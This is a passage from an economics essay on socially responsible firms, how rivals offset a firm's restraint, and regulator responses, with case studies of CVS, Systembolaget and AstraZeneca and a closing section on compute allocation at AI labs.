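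The harm-only firm lowers both emissions and welfare, as Buchanan's argument predicts. The full-welfare firm uses the cleanest technology of the three, but total emissions rise by almost a fifth because it sells so much more. Ranking the firms by emissions therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by welfare. In the best possible arrangement, both firms would sell 12.83 units, emissions would be higher still at 115.5, and welfare would be 247.

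These results come from a case where harm is well below the full-welfare firm's tipping point. When each firm sells 9.20, one more unit from firm 2 is worth 25 − 9.20 − 0.5 × 9.20, or 11.19, to buyers who disregard pollution. (The 0.5 reflects that the two products are only partial substitutes.) Subtracting the basic cost of 1 leaves 10.19. Now let each unit of emissions do harm s. The cheapest combination of cleaning and harm is to emit 5 − s/2 per unit, and together they cost

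5s − s²/4

With s at 1, as in the table, this is 4.75, far less than 10.19, so the firm expands. The two are equal when s is about 2.3. Beyond that, the full-welfare firm would sell less than a profit-maximizer, and at about 4.8 it would withdraw. The large expansion in the table therefore depends on the chosen level of harm, and with s at 3 the same firm would contract.

The pattern does survive a change in how closely the products compete. Borsenberger and colleagues repeat the exercise with weaker and with stronger substitution between the two products, and the full-welfare firm still expands and raises welfare while the harm-only firm lowers it. (In the case of close substitutes, the published figures for emissions and welfare with two profit-seekers have changed places.)

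### Does it hurt when a responsible firm withdraws?

Borsenberger and colleagues also consider harm that rises with the square of total emissions E:

harm = (θ/2) × E²

When θ is 0.1, the full-welfare firm sells nothing and leaves the market to its rival. The published welfare figure drops from 274 with two profit-seekers to 194. They conclude that a firm's commitment to the common good can hurt society by handing its rival a monopoly, and they suggest production quotas for profit-driven firms to leave room for mission-driven ones. (The French postal group La Poste, which they describe as mission-driven, helped to fund the research and employs two of the five researchers.)

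The figures do not support that conclusion, because they appear to mix two values for the harm from one more unit of emissions. The full-welfare firm's decisions fit the formula above, in which that harm is θE. The welfare figures and the best possible outcome fit a harm of θ²E, which is ten times smaller when θ is 0.1.

The case of two profit-seekers makes the mismatch easy to check. Before subtracting harm, their output is worth 314.5 to society. They emit 90.19, so with θ at 0.1

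harm = 0.05 × 90.19² = 406.7

and welfare is 314.5 − 406.7, or about −92. The published 274 results from multiplying by 0.005 instead of 0.05. After the full-welfare firm withdraws, its rival sells 11.5 units, which are worth 209.8 before harm, and emits 56.37. Then

harm = 0.05 × 56.37² = 158.9

and welfare is about 51.

| Firm 2's aim (θ = 0.1) | Firm 2 sells | Total emissions | Published welfare | Recomputed welfare |
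|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 9.20 | 90.2 | 274 | −92 |
| Profit − 0.3 × harm | 4.42 | 68.1 | 240 | 31 |
| Full welfare | 0 | 56.4 | 194 | 51 |

The ranking reverses when harm is this severe. Two profit-seekers do more damage than their products are worth, and the responsible firm helps by leaving. Its rival expands from 9.2 units to 11.5, but total emissions still fall by more than a third. Welfare could be higher still, at about 121, if both firms stayed and each sold about 5.9 much cleaner units, but firm 2 cannot bring that about alone.

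If the smaller harm is the one intended, the welfare figure of 274 for two profit-seekers is right, but the full-welfare firm's decision is wrong. The firm would stay and sell about 15 units, and welfare would be about 286. On either reading, society does better with the full-welfare firm than with a second profit-seeker.

The published results for the harm-only firm have further problems. At θ = 0.2, the firm also leaves the market in the published figures, but under the model's own conditions it would sell about 1.6 units. At θ = 0.01, the published figure is 9.13 units, but it should be about 8.5. The results with proportional harm can be reproduced.

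### A firm that must break even

A full-welfare firm's survival can also be threatened in a different way, because it earns too little. In the two-firm market it expands until its margin equals h, so it earns h on each unit. When h is 3, it sells 6 units and makes 18, more than the 16 it would make by seeking profit. But when h is 1, it sells 10 units and makes only 10. If staying in business costs 12, it then has to cut its sales to about 9.5 units to raise the price. With no harm, it would sell at cost and earn nothing towards its fixed costs.

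Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Regulation, Market Power, and Socially Responsible Firms*, add this constraint to their earlier duopoly. A profit-seeker again competes with a full-welfare firm, but their products are now weaker substitutes and each firm pays a fixed cost. Harm is proportional to emissions. As long as the fixed cost is no more than 62.26, the full-welfare firm covers it and behaves as before. Above that level, it must find more money by selling less at a higher price or by making each unit more cheaply and with more emissions.

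At the socially best emissions of 4.5 per unit, a small increase in emissions cuts production costs at a rate of 1 and lowers the price buyers will pay at a rate of only 0.2. A firm short of money can therefore gain at a rate of 0.8 by emitting slightly more.

| Fixed cost per firm | Full-welfare firm sells | Its emissions per unit | Total emissions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.26 | 17.29 | 4.50 | 125.7 | 163.9 |
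| 80 | 15.85 | 4.54 | 120.7 | 128.2 |

The products become dirtier, but total emissions fall because the firm sells fewer of them. Welfare drops sharply, mainly because two firms each pay an extra 17.74 in fixed costs. Those costs account for 35.5 of the drop, and the change in behaviour accounts for about 0.2. In this example, the break-even constraint makes the firm compromise its principles, but the compromise does little damage.

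Taxes can tighten the constraint. At a fixed cost of 62.26, a tax of 0.25 on each unit of emissions leaves the full-welfare firm short of money, and its emissions per unit rise from 4.50 to 4.52. A tax of 0.7 weakens its rival enough to ease the pressure slightly, so the firm's emissions per unit rise only to 4.51. Both taxes reduce total emissions, but they also reduce welfare, to 160.8 and 148.2 respectively, because the two firms together were already selling too little. If the government spends the revenue from the 0.7 tax on a subsidy for each unit sold, total emissions fall from 125.7 to 122.0 and welfare rises from 163.9 to 165.0.

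Subsidizing only the full-welfare firm has no effect while it can cover its costs, because its decisions don't depend on how much money it has left over. At a fixed cost of 80, the firm struggles to cover its costs, and a subsidy of 0.7 per unit lets it sell 16.84 units instead of 15.85 and bring its emissions per unit back down to 4.51.

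## Does one firm's restraint reduce total harm once rivals respond?

In the severe-harm example of Borsenberger and colleagues, the rival's sales rose from 9.2 units to 11.5 when the full-welfare firm left the market, replacing a quarter of what that firm had sold. The rival offset, which is the part of one firm's cut in output that its rivals make up by producing more, was small in this example because the two products were only partial substitutes.

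When the goods are identical, the offset is larger. In the two-firm market, where firm 2 sells (12 − q₁)/2, it is a half.

More rivals replace more of the cut. Each profit-seeker expands until its sales equal the margin, 12 − Q, so n of them together sell n(12 − Q). Solving for their combined output R gives

R = n(12 − q₁) / (n + 1)

For each unit firm 1 cuts, its n rivals therefore add n/(n + 1) of a unit. Suppose four firms share the market and sell 2.4 units each, or 9.6 in total. If one closes, the other three raise their sales to 3 each, for a total of 9. The closure removes 2.4 units, but total sales fall by only 0.6, a quarter of the cut.

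Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, derives the same fraction for industries where only some firms pay for their emissions. With a straight-line demand curve, the offset depends only on the number of firms outside the policy. In the four-firm market, persuading a second firm to hold back lowers the offset from three-quarters to two-thirds. If a third firm joins them, the remaining firm still makes up half of what the other three give up.

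How much of firm 1's cut the rival replaces also depends on the rival's own aim. A rival with a weight of 0.5 on consumer surplus replaces only a third of the cut. A full-welfare rival replaces all of it, because it keeps the market total at 12 − h whatever firm 1 does.

### When restraint raises total harm

So far each firm's output has done the same harm. Now let a unit from firm 1 do harm h₁ and a unit from firm 2 do harm h₂. Once firm 2 has responded, total harm is

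h₁q₁ + h₂(12 − q₁)/2 = 6h₂ + (h₁ − h₂/2) × q₁

If h₂ is more than twice h₁, the bracket is negative and total harm rises when firm 1 sells less. For example, if h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 5, two profit-maximizers sell 4 units each and cause total harm of 28. If firm 1 instead counts its harm in full, it sells 2.67 units, firm 2 sells 4.67, and total harm rises to 28.67.

Fowlie's *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (2007) gives a general condition for this reversal when regulation covers only part of an industry. With one restrained firm and n equally harmful rivals, the condition reduces to h₂ > h₁ × (n + 1)/n.

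| Rivals | Share of the cut they replace | Harm per unit at which restraint backfires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | more than 2 times firm 1's |
| 2 | 67% | more than 1.5 times |
| 3 | 75% | more than 1.33 times |
| 10 | 91% | more than 1.1 times |

Would a harm-internalizing firm notice? In Cournot competition it takes its rival's sales as given, so it cuts output even when the cut backfires. Suppose instead that firm 1 commits to its output first, foresees firm 2's response and counts the whole industry's harm. Its best output is then

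q₁ = 6 − β(h₁ − h₂/2)

A firm that moves first sells 6 units even if it cares only about profit, because its commitment leads firm 2 to sell less. With h₁ = 2, h₂ = 5 and β = 1, the harm-internalizing firm sells 6.5 units to displace a dirtier competitor, and total harm falls from 27 to 26.75. A firm that counted only its own harm would never expand for this reason.

The argument for expansion rests on three assumptions. One is that firms compete by choosing quantities. If they instead set prices for an identical good, Ritz shows that rivals replace the entire cut, so restraint increases total harm if the rivals are even slightly more harmful per unit. Rivals replace less of the cut when goods are differentiated. When two firms choose quantities and their products are half-substitutes, as in the duopoly of Borsenberger and colleagues, the rival replaces a quarter of the cut, so restraint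 backfires only if the rival is more than four times as harmful. Contracts for future delivery have the opposite effect. By Fowlie's formulas, they raise the share replaced between two firms from a half to two-thirds, so the rival needs to be only 1.5 times as harmful, rather than twice, before restraint starts to backfire.

Rivals also need spare capacity to replace the output that a firm gives up. Fowlie's theoretical results assume that no firm has reached its capacity limit.

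Finally, firm 1 has to be right about whose output is more harmful. Suppose both firms do harm of 2 per unit, but firm 1 believes its rival does 5. Firm 1 then sells 6.5 units when it should sell 5, and total harm is 18.5 instead of 17. This mistake is tempting for any firm that wants to grow, including an AI lab that considers its competitors less careful. Two firms can each believe the other is more than twice as harmful, but at most one can be right.

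### When the regulator responds too

A government may also change its policy when a firm changes its aim. In Villena's model, a regulator sets the emissions tax that maximizes welfare, given the aims of a social firm and a profit-seeking rival. A social firm that gives full weight to consumers leads to less environmental damage than one that gives full weight to harm, and a firm that gives full weight to harm leads to no less damage than a profit-maximizer. Villena attributes this to the regulator setting a higher tax because the consumer-friendly firm produces so much.

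The published damage figures cannot be right, however. With a consumer-friendly firm, damage is

−(a + 16)/49

where a is the size of the market. This is negative for every market size, so the firms would have to clean up more pollution than they emit. The cause appears to be a slip in the regulator's objective, which values output at Q − Q²/2 although the model's demand curve implies aQ − Q²/2. With the missing a restored, damage is (15a − 32)/49 with a consumer-friendly firm and (12a − 25)/38 with either a profit-maximizer or a harm-internalizing firm. All of these are positive once a exceeds about 2.1, and the ranking survives. At a = 5 the consumer-friendly firm leads to about 5 percent less damage than the other two.

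Holding the tax fixed shows how much of this comes from the regulator. The figures below use the corrected model with a = 5.

| Social firm's aim | Damage if the tax stays at 0.53 | Tax the regulator chooses | Damage at that tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Profit + consumer surplus | 1.32 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| Profit − harm | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

If the tax stays the same, the harm-internalizing firm reduces damage by a third, while the consumer-friendly firm increases it by more than 40 percent. The regulator then treats the harm-internalizing firm's concern for harm as a substitute for the tax and lowers the tax by exactly 0.5, so total damage returns to its original level.

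Villena and Quinteros revisit the question, assuming that damage rises with the square of emissions. In their main version, firms choose how much pollution to treat, then the regulator sets the tax, and then the firms choose output. Total emissions are now positive for all three aims, which removes the most obvious problem. But the harm-internalizing firm now raises emissions above the level with two profit-maximizers, which makes the ranking even more striking than before.

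Some values for individual firms are still impossible. If the gap between a and c is 1 and the social firm gives full weight to consumers, its rival sells nothing but still treats 0.15 units of pollution and collects a payment for it. When the social firm gives full weight to harm, it treats 0.24 units although it produces only 0.09, and the rival treats a negative amount, −0.06. The tax is also negative, so the regulator is paying firms to pollute because it has no other way to get them to produce more.

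Villena and Quinteros define the tax as non-negative. Solving the model again with this one added constraint changes only the result for the harm-internalizing firm.

| Social firm's aim | Total emissions, published formulas | Total emissions with no negative tax |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Profit + consumer surplus | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Profit − harm | 0.409 | 0.241 |

If the regulator cannot pay firms to pollute, the harm-internalizing firm leads to much lower emissions than a profit-maximizer, and to nearly the same emissions as the consumer-friendly firm. Which of the last two leads to lower emissions remains unsettled, because in both cases one of the firms still treats more pollution than its own output creates. Villena and Quinteros's other version, in which the regulator and the firms choose at the same time, has the same flaw, but there emissions are lowest with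 the harm-internalizing firm, at 0.17, compared with 0.23 for two profit-maximizers and 0.25 with the consumer-friendly firm. The claim that valuing consumers is better for the environment than counting harm therefore holds only if the regulator relaxes its policy when a firm shows restraint, and the stronger finding, that counting harm raises emissions, holds only if the regulator goes as far as subsidizing pollution.

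### Shoppers who hold back

Consumers who buy less for the sake of others face a similar offset. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2023), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, call it dampening. If one person takes fewer flights, the price falls very slightly and everyone else flies slightly more. The change in price is tiny, but it reaches every other buyer, so their combined response does not vanish however large the market is. The share of the person's cut that survives is

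S′ / (S′ − D′)

where S′ measures how strongly supply responds to the price and D′, which is negative, does the same for demand. If the two respond equally strongly, half of the cut survives.

Dampening also weakens the motive for restraint. Suppose a person would give up $50 to keep a ton of carbon dioxide out of the air. If they know that half of any cut will be offset, they will give up only $25 to emit a ton less. Kaufmann and colleagues show that people then consume too much even if each cares about the harm as much as a social planner would. They also show that dampening equals the share of a tax that falls on producers, which other economists have measured. Estimates range from 0.2 for carbon taxes on fuel in Finland to as much as 0.94 for value-added tax in the European Union. Across that range, a person who values keeping a ton out of the air at $50 behaves as if the market paid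 them between $10 and $47 to emit it.

The same thing happens to a firm that moves first. If both firms do harm of 2 per unit and firm 1 counts all of it, firm 1 foresees that firm 2 will replace half of each unit it gives up. It therefore counts a net harm of 1 against each unit it sells, rather than 2, and sells 5 units. If it overlooked the replacement when it counted harm, it would sell 4.

Many people overlook how other consumers respond when they cut back. Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American consumers about reducing their use of goods such as fuel and meat. They found that 54 percent expected total consumption to fall by the full amount of their cut, while about 43 percent expected other people's consumption to offset some or all of it. In a market with a single good, consumers who make this mistake hold back more, which leaves society better off. The mistake can cause harm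 where a clean product competes with a dirty one. People may buy too much of the clean product because they don't realize that they are pushing other buyers towards the dirty one.

### When restraint carries through

Limited capacity has opposite effects on restraint by shoppers and by firms. If airlines cannot add or remove flights, another passenger takes the seat that one gives up, and dampening is complete. But if a firm's rivals cannot produce more, they cannot fill the gap it leaves. Suppose firm 2 can make at most 4 units and firm 1 charges itself 2 per unit. Firm 1 then sells 3 units instead of 4, and the market total also falls by one unit. The effect may be temporary, since the margin rises from 4 to 5 and gives firm 2 a reason to build more capacity.

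Rivals also offset a smaller share of a firm's cut in emissions when some of the cut comes from cleaner production, because that part leaves no gap in output for them to fill. With the filter from the earlier example and the same charge of 2, firm 1 emits 3.33 units less and firm 2 emits 0.67 more, an offset of 20 percent instead of 50. Ritz finds a similar difference in the European market for cold-rolled steel, where 12 producers faced a carbon price and 3 foreign ones did not. If the 12 could cut emissions only by producing less, the foreign firms would offset about 75 percent of the cut. If they also made each ton of steel almost 20 percent cleaner, the offset would be around 25 to 30 percent.

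A rival sometimes responds to a cut by reducing its own sales. In one of Ritz's examples, buyers respond weakly to price, and the price climbs ever more steeply as supply shrinks. A rival with 40 percent of the market then gains more from the higher price than from extra sales, so it cuts a quarter of a unit for each unit the others cut. Ritz regards such cases as unusual. With a straight-line demand curve, a rival that joins the cut gives up profit it could earn by selling more. If both firms in the two-firm example cut their sales to 3 units, each earns 18 instead of 16, but firm 2 could then earn 20.25 by raising its sales to 4.5.

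A rule that binds every firm leaves no exempt rivals to offset the reductions. Fowlie simulated a cap on greenhouse gases from the power stations that supply California. When the cap exempted stations in other states, their extra emissions offset 62 to 65 percent of the reduction in California, and total emissions fell by about 3 percent. A cap on all the stations lowered total emissions by 9 to 10 percent, at little more than a third of the cost per ton.

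Fowlie proves that when the demand curve is a straight line, charging every firm for its emissions always lowers the total. Charging only some firms can lower it more, however. In the example where firm 1 does harm of 2 per unit and firm 2 does 5, charging both firms for their harm lowers the total from 28 to 15.33. Charging only firm 2 lowers it to 14.67, because the cleaner firm then takes over more of the dirtier one's sales. Charging only firm 1 raises it to 28.67.

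## Do real firms with such aims behave as the models say?

In September 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in all of its more than 7,800 shops. Its rivals could still sell as much as they liked, so CVS was like a firm that counts harm against its profits while its competitors do not. Sweden's state-owned alcohol shops also restrain their sales, but they have almost no competitors. AstraZeneca promised to sell its Covid-19 vaccine without profit, and its case tests the opposite prediction, that a firm expands when it values its customers' gains.

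### CVS gives up tobacco

CVS presented its decision to stop selling tobacco as a public-health measure. It renamed itself CVS Health and ran a large advertising campaign that encouraged smokers to quit. Fortune (2015) put the lost tobacco sales at about $2 billion a year, which was less than 2 percent of the company's revenue. A commercial motive could also explain the decision. According to *Banning Tobacco Sales at the Retail Pharmacy*, CVS believed it would gain if insurers saw it as a partner in health care. The decision therefore does not show how much weight CVS gave to harm, but it does show what happens when one seller withdraws.

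In *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017) followed 8,952 cigarette-buying households that regularly scanned their shopping for a market-research firm. They counted a household as having stopped buying if it recorded no cigarette purchase for six months. Within a year, 31 percent of the 185 households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS stopped, compared with 19 percent of those that had bought only elsewhere.

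Part of that gap existed because the CVS-only households bought less, a median of 4 packs in three months compared with 10 for households that shopped elsewhere. After adjusting for this and for income, education and other characteristics, Polinski and colleagues found that the CVS-only households were 38 percent more likely to stop (95 percent confidence interval, 6 to 81 percent).

These figures give a rough measure of the rival offset. If the withdrawal raised the rate of stopping by 38 percent, about 24 percent of the CVS-only households would have stopped anyway. Of the remaining 76 percent, about a tenth stopped because of the withdrawal and nine-tenths kept buying elsewhere. Across the confidence interval, that last share ranges from 85 to 98 percent. This measure counts households, not packs, and some households that switched shops may have bought less.

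When shops set prices for an identical good, theory predicts that rivals will replace all the sales that one shop gives up. A pack of cigarettes is the same everywhere, but a shop down the road is less convenient than the one a customer is standing in. *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which 11 to 30 percent of cigarette purchases were unplanned. Some of those purchases would not happen if the shop didn't sell cigarettes.

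### How far total sales fell

Polinski and colleagues also compared cigarette sales in 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the market with sales in Colorado, Oregon and Washington, where it had no pharmacies. They reported that smokers in the 13 states bought 5.31 fewer packs each over eight months. That came to 95 million packs, which they described as 1 percent of sales.

Those figures are inconsistent. If 5.31 packs were 1 percent of what a smoker bought in eight months, the average smoker would have bought more than two packs a day. In Phillips and colleagues' survey data, even daily smokers averaged 14 cigarettes a day, or 0.7 of a pack.

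The estimate of 95 million fewer packs is probably too high. It comes from a statistical model that estimates an immediate change in purchases when CVS withdrew and a change in trend afterwards. The immediate change was a rise of 0.52 packs per smoker per month, which Polinski and colleagues left out of the total because it was not statistically significant. Including it reduces the estimated fall from 5.31 packs per smoker to about 1.15, and from 95 million packs overall to about 21 million.

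CVS's sales also support the lower figure. At about $6 a pack, sales of $2 billion a year come to about 220 million packs nationwide over eight months. If half of those were sold in the 13 states, a fall of 95 million packs would mean that rivals replaced only 14 percent of what CVS had sold there, which is hard to reconcile with the household data. A fall of 21 million would mean that they replaced about 80 percent.

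CVS funded the study and employed everyone who wrote it, so independent evidence matters. Ali Goli and Pradeep Chintagunta's *What Happens When a Retailer Drops a Product Category?* (2021) examines a national pharmacy chain whose withdrawal from cigarette sales has the same dates as CVS's. Its online appendices compare smokers who had been loyal to that chain with smokers loyal to other drugstores. The chain's loyal customers made fewer trips to buy cigarettes but bought more on each trip, and Goli and Chintagunta detected no significant change in the total. Cigarette sales rose at rival drugstores within 2.5 kilometres of the chain's shops, most clearly within one kilometre.

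Phillips and colleagues found that in the cities where CVS had the largest share of pharmacies, people who do not smoke every day cut down by about 0.4 cigarettes per smoking day, from an average of about 4. Daily smokers, who made up 78 percent of the sample and smoked far more, showed no significant change. Even if the occasional smokers had smoked every day, their cut would have lowered total consumption in those cities by less than 1 percent. Phillips and colleagues ran the same test on Rite Aid, a chain that went on selling tobacco, and found no effect. *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) reports more attempts to quit in urban counties with many CVS shops, but an attempt to quit is a weaker result than a fall in smoking.

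The withdrawal also reduced the chain's other sales, because smokers who no longer came in for cigarettes bought their milk and batteries elsewhere too. The Foster School of Business's *Unhealthy Sales*, a summary of Goli and Chintagunta's work, puts the loss at up to 4 percent of gross store sales. INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021) also describes the 4 percent as a fall in sales of products other than tobacco. Non-smokers shifted slightly towards the chain, but not enough to make up the loss in the short term. This fits the models' prediction that a firm that holds back alone will earn less while its neighbours earn more. Those neighbours had little reason to copy it, and according to Truth Initiative's *Tobacco & Pharmacies* (2019), no other major pharmacy chain had done so five years later.

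### Systembolaget and the missing rivals

Systembolaget, a company the Swedish state set up in 1955, has a monopoly on retail sales of drinks above 3.5 percent alcohol. It has a mandate to reduce alcohol-related harm, has no profit motive, and reports to the Ministry of Health and Social Affairs, according to *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* (Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues, 2018).

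Low sales alone would not show that Systembolaget counts harm, because a profit-seeking monopolist also restricts sales to charge more. But Systembolaget does not price like one. It adds a fixed charge and 19 percent to the wholesale price, and Stockwell and colleagues expect that average prices would rise by 1 to 6 percent if private liquor shops took over. Systembolaget holds sales down in other ways. When Stockwell and colleagues wrote, it had only 436 shops, closed them on Sundays and did little to promote its products. Its cheapest drinks also cost more than the cheapest in private shops probably would.

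Stockwell and colleagues modelled two replacements. In one, private liquor shops open in three times as many locations and for longer hours. In the other, all 6,900 Swedish grocery shops sell alcohol. They took the effect of each change from earlier studies, mostly Canadian, American and Swedish, and added the effects together. They then estimated deaths once from international data on how drinking affects the risk of each disease, and again from the past relationship in Sweden between drinking and deaths from cirrhosis, injury and suicide.

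| If Systembolaget gave way to | Alcohol consumption | Extra deaths a year, disease risks | Extra deaths a year, Swedish trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private liquor shops | +20% | 763 | 850 |
| Grocery shops | +31% | 1,234 | 1,418 |

By the first method, a 20 percent rise in drinking increases alcohol-related deaths by 47 percent, which suggests that each extra litre does much more harm than the last. Most of that steepness comes from the model's assumption that light drinking protects against heart disease and diabetes, and that this protection fades as people drink more. Without those two groups of diseases, deaths rise from about 2,080 to 2,540, or by 22 percent, almost in proportion to drinking. Stockwell and colleagues note that other researchers increasingly doubt the protective effect.

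The two methods agree fairly well on deaths, but both use the same consumption forecast, so their agreement doesn't confirm that forecast. The largest item in the liquor-shop forecast is a 13 percent rise in drinking because the cheapest bottles would become cheaper. This estimate is based on how drinkers responded to minimum prices in one Canadian province, Saskatchewan. Actual privatisations are better evidence that drinking would rise. A review for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention covered 12 of them and found a median increase of 44 percent in sales of the drinks concerned. The results ranged from no change to a rise of 305 percent, so the size of any increase in Sweden is very uncertain.

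Systembolaget's restraint can have such a large effect because no other shop is allowed to replace the sales it gives up, whereas the rival in the two-firm market replaces half of any cut.

The nearest thing Systembolaget has to competition is the alcohol Swedes bring home from abroad. Leifman and Norström (2025), in *The relationship between private import of alcoholic beverages and domestic sales*, compared these imports with domestic sales in quarterly data from 2002 to 2023. They conclude that domestic sales do not influence imports, which would mean that imports do not replace any of the sales Systembolaget loses. Their estimate is too imprecise to establish this. It puts the rise in imports at 0.6 litres for each litre less that Systembolaget sells, but the margin of error runs from a small fall to a rise of 1.4 litres. The result is clearer in the other direction. Each extra litre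 of imports goes with 0.46 litres less in domestic sales, so cheap foreign alcohol adds to total drinking. Stockwell and colleagues allow for a small shift from imports and other unrecorded alcohol to Swedish shops, which is one reason their 20 percent is lower than the 27 percent they get by adding up the effects on recorded sales.

The company's managers do not deserve all the credit for this restraint, because Parliament sets the alcohol taxes and age limits and protects the monopoly by law. The modelling measures the effect of the whole policy system, of which the harm-internalizing retailer is one part.

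### AstraZeneca's vaccine at cost

Oxford University scientists developed the vaccine with technology that relied almost entirely on public money. They first hoped to share it with any manufacturer willing to make it available free of charge, according to *Towards a new model of global health justice*. In 2020 Oxford licensed it to AstraZeneca instead. The company promised to make no profit on it anywhere during the pandemic, and none in low- and middle-income countries after that. Oxford made these promises a condition of the deal, so they reflect the university's aims at least as much as the company's.

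The average price ranged from $3.00 to $5.55 a dose across country income groups, the lowest of any developer, according to *Which roads lead to access*, a comparison of six models of vaccine development. Pfizer charged about $21 in rich countries and about $11 in middle-income ones. Johnson & Johnson had also promised not to profit during the emergency, yet its vaccine cost around $10, so a no-profit pledge does not guarantee the lowest price.

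The volume was also high. By November 2021, less than a year after the first approval, AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied 2 billion doses to more than 170 countries. But Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, which sought a profit, made about 3 billion doses in 2021. This comparison shows no sign that forgoing profit increased output.

In the models, a lower price lets buyers take more. But in 2021 governments wanted more vaccine than factories could make, so capacity set the quantity and a low price mainly saved buyers money. If AstraZeneca's aim raised output, it did so by leading the company to put more effort into building capacity. *Contrasting academic approaches to COVID-19 vaccine production and distribution* describes how the company passed the technology to many manufacturers at once and drew in money from governments and charities. It also credits the company's administrative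 and financial strength, which a large profit-seeking drug company would also have had. The vaccine was also easier to store than Pfizer's, as *Vaccine Development against COVID-19* points out, which would have widened its use at any price.

The shortage also explains why the profits of AstraZeneca's rivals did not fall. In the two-firm market, a benefit-valuing firm's expansion cuts its competitor's profit by almost two-thirds. But *Political Prioritization of Access to Medicines and Right to Health* reports that in 2021 Pfizer's profit doubled and Moderna went from a loss to a profit of about $12 billion.

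In November 2021 AstraZeneca announced that it would start to earn a modest profit on new orders, while still supplying poor countries at cost. It reasoned that Covid-19 was changing from a pandemic into a permanent disease. The World Health Organization did not declare the global emergency over until May 2023. AstraZeneca had pledged to restrain its price during the "pandemic", a term that was open to interpretation.

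### Weighing the clots

In March 2021 European doctors reported a rare combination of blood clots and low platelet counts in people who had recently received the vaccine. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal. By then about 25 million people in the region had received a dose. In April the agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect and concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

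That judgement was about the average recipient, and the balance of benefit and harm varied greatly with age. The Winton Centre at Cambridge University estimated it for places with little virus circulating. Vaccinating 100,000 people in their sixties would prevent about 14 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks and cause 0.2 serious clotting cases. For people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 clotting cases. Britain's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 receive a different vaccine where one was available, and later raised the age to 40. Denmark, which had few infections and other vaccines on order, stopped using AstraZeneca's altogether.

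This caution did little harm because other vaccines were available. The case for restraint is usually weaker when rivals will supply what a firm withholds, but here it was stronger, because a young person who was refused one vaccine could have another without the same risk.

AstraZeneca updated its safety information and continued to supply the vaccine, leaving public bodies to decide who should receive it. This is weak evidence of whether the company was a harm-internalizing firm. The clots injured people who took the vaccine, not outsiders, so they reduced consumers' gains. A firm that valued only its customers would have had just as much reason to worry about the clots.

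### Which results are causal

Only the CVS studies observe a change in a firm's conduct and compare people it affected with people it did not. They support the claim that the withdrawal and the advertising campaign, which began at the same time, together caused at most a small reduction in smoking, mainly among occasional smokers. The Systembolaget figures are a forecast that combines causal estimates from other places. The AstraZeneca evidence compares prices and volumes across companies that differed in many other ways. AstraZeneca's low price is consistent with a benefit-valuing firm, but its volume is equally consistent with a profit-seeker that had the same partners and funding.

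The sizes of these effects suggest that a firm's market share can matter more than how strongly it pursues its aim. CVS stopped selling tobacco entirely, but all American pharmacies together sold only about 4.5 percent of the country's cigarettes in 2009, according to an estimate cited by Phillips and colleagues. Systembolaget restrains its sales much less, but it sells most of the alcohol that Swedes drink, and its restraint may keep national consumption about a sixth lower than it would be with private liquor shops.

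How long each firm kept to its aims varied with its legal and financial circumstances. The law has kept Systembolaget's rivals out since 1955, even after Sweden joined the European Union in 1995 and had to give up its monopolies on importing and wholesaling alcohol. CVS had no such protection, but it had given up only a small part of its revenue. AstraZeneca's worldwide no-profit pledge lasted about 18 months.

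## What are output and harm for an AI lab in a race?

In the two-firm market and in the tobacco, alcohol and vaccine cases, each sale produced both the benefit and the harm. An AI lab can separate the two more easily. Its main input is computing power, or compute, which it can use in three ways. It can run finished models that answer customers' questions or write their code, do capability research to train stronger models, or do safety research to make models less likely to cause harm.

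Customers benefit mainly from an AI lab's service, while the risk of catastrophe comes mainly from its research. A lab can therefore expand its service while slowing its research, acting like a benefit-valuing firm in the first activity and a harm-internalizing firm in the second.

The three uses compete for the same chips. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told investors its compute is "a single, fungible pool". By Gan's reading of the company's accounts, paying customers took at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar split for 2025 from press reports, with $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for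 serving customers. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

The separation is incomplete because research eventually benefits customers too. Gan values the services customers receive at the square root of the product of model quality and the compute used to serve them. If a lab used 45 percent of its compute to serve customers and 50 percent for capability research, moving all of the research compute to customers would raise the value of its services by about 45 percent. Completing the research would make the models ten times better, which would more than triple that value. So a lab that cares about its customers also has a reason to do the dangerous research. Serving customers carries some danger as well, since a powerful model can do damage while in use.

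### A harm that also strikes the lab

Each unit from the factory did a known amount of harm, and the harm stopped when production stopped. In models of AI development, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, or something equally final. Research changes only its probability, and if it happens, no later cut in research can undo it. Hart and Zingales based their case for a corporate conscience on harms that owners cannot repair afterwards.

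A catastrophe would also destroy the lab, so even a lab that cares only about money has a reason to avoid one. A factory owner with the same attitude ignores the smoke the factory emits. Suppose three labs would each be worth $100 billion if all goes well, and one of them considers an experiment that adds 1 percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. The experiment would cost that lab $1 billion in expected value, so it counts some of the harm even if its β is zero. It ignores the $2 billion its rivals would lose and all losses to the rest of humanity.

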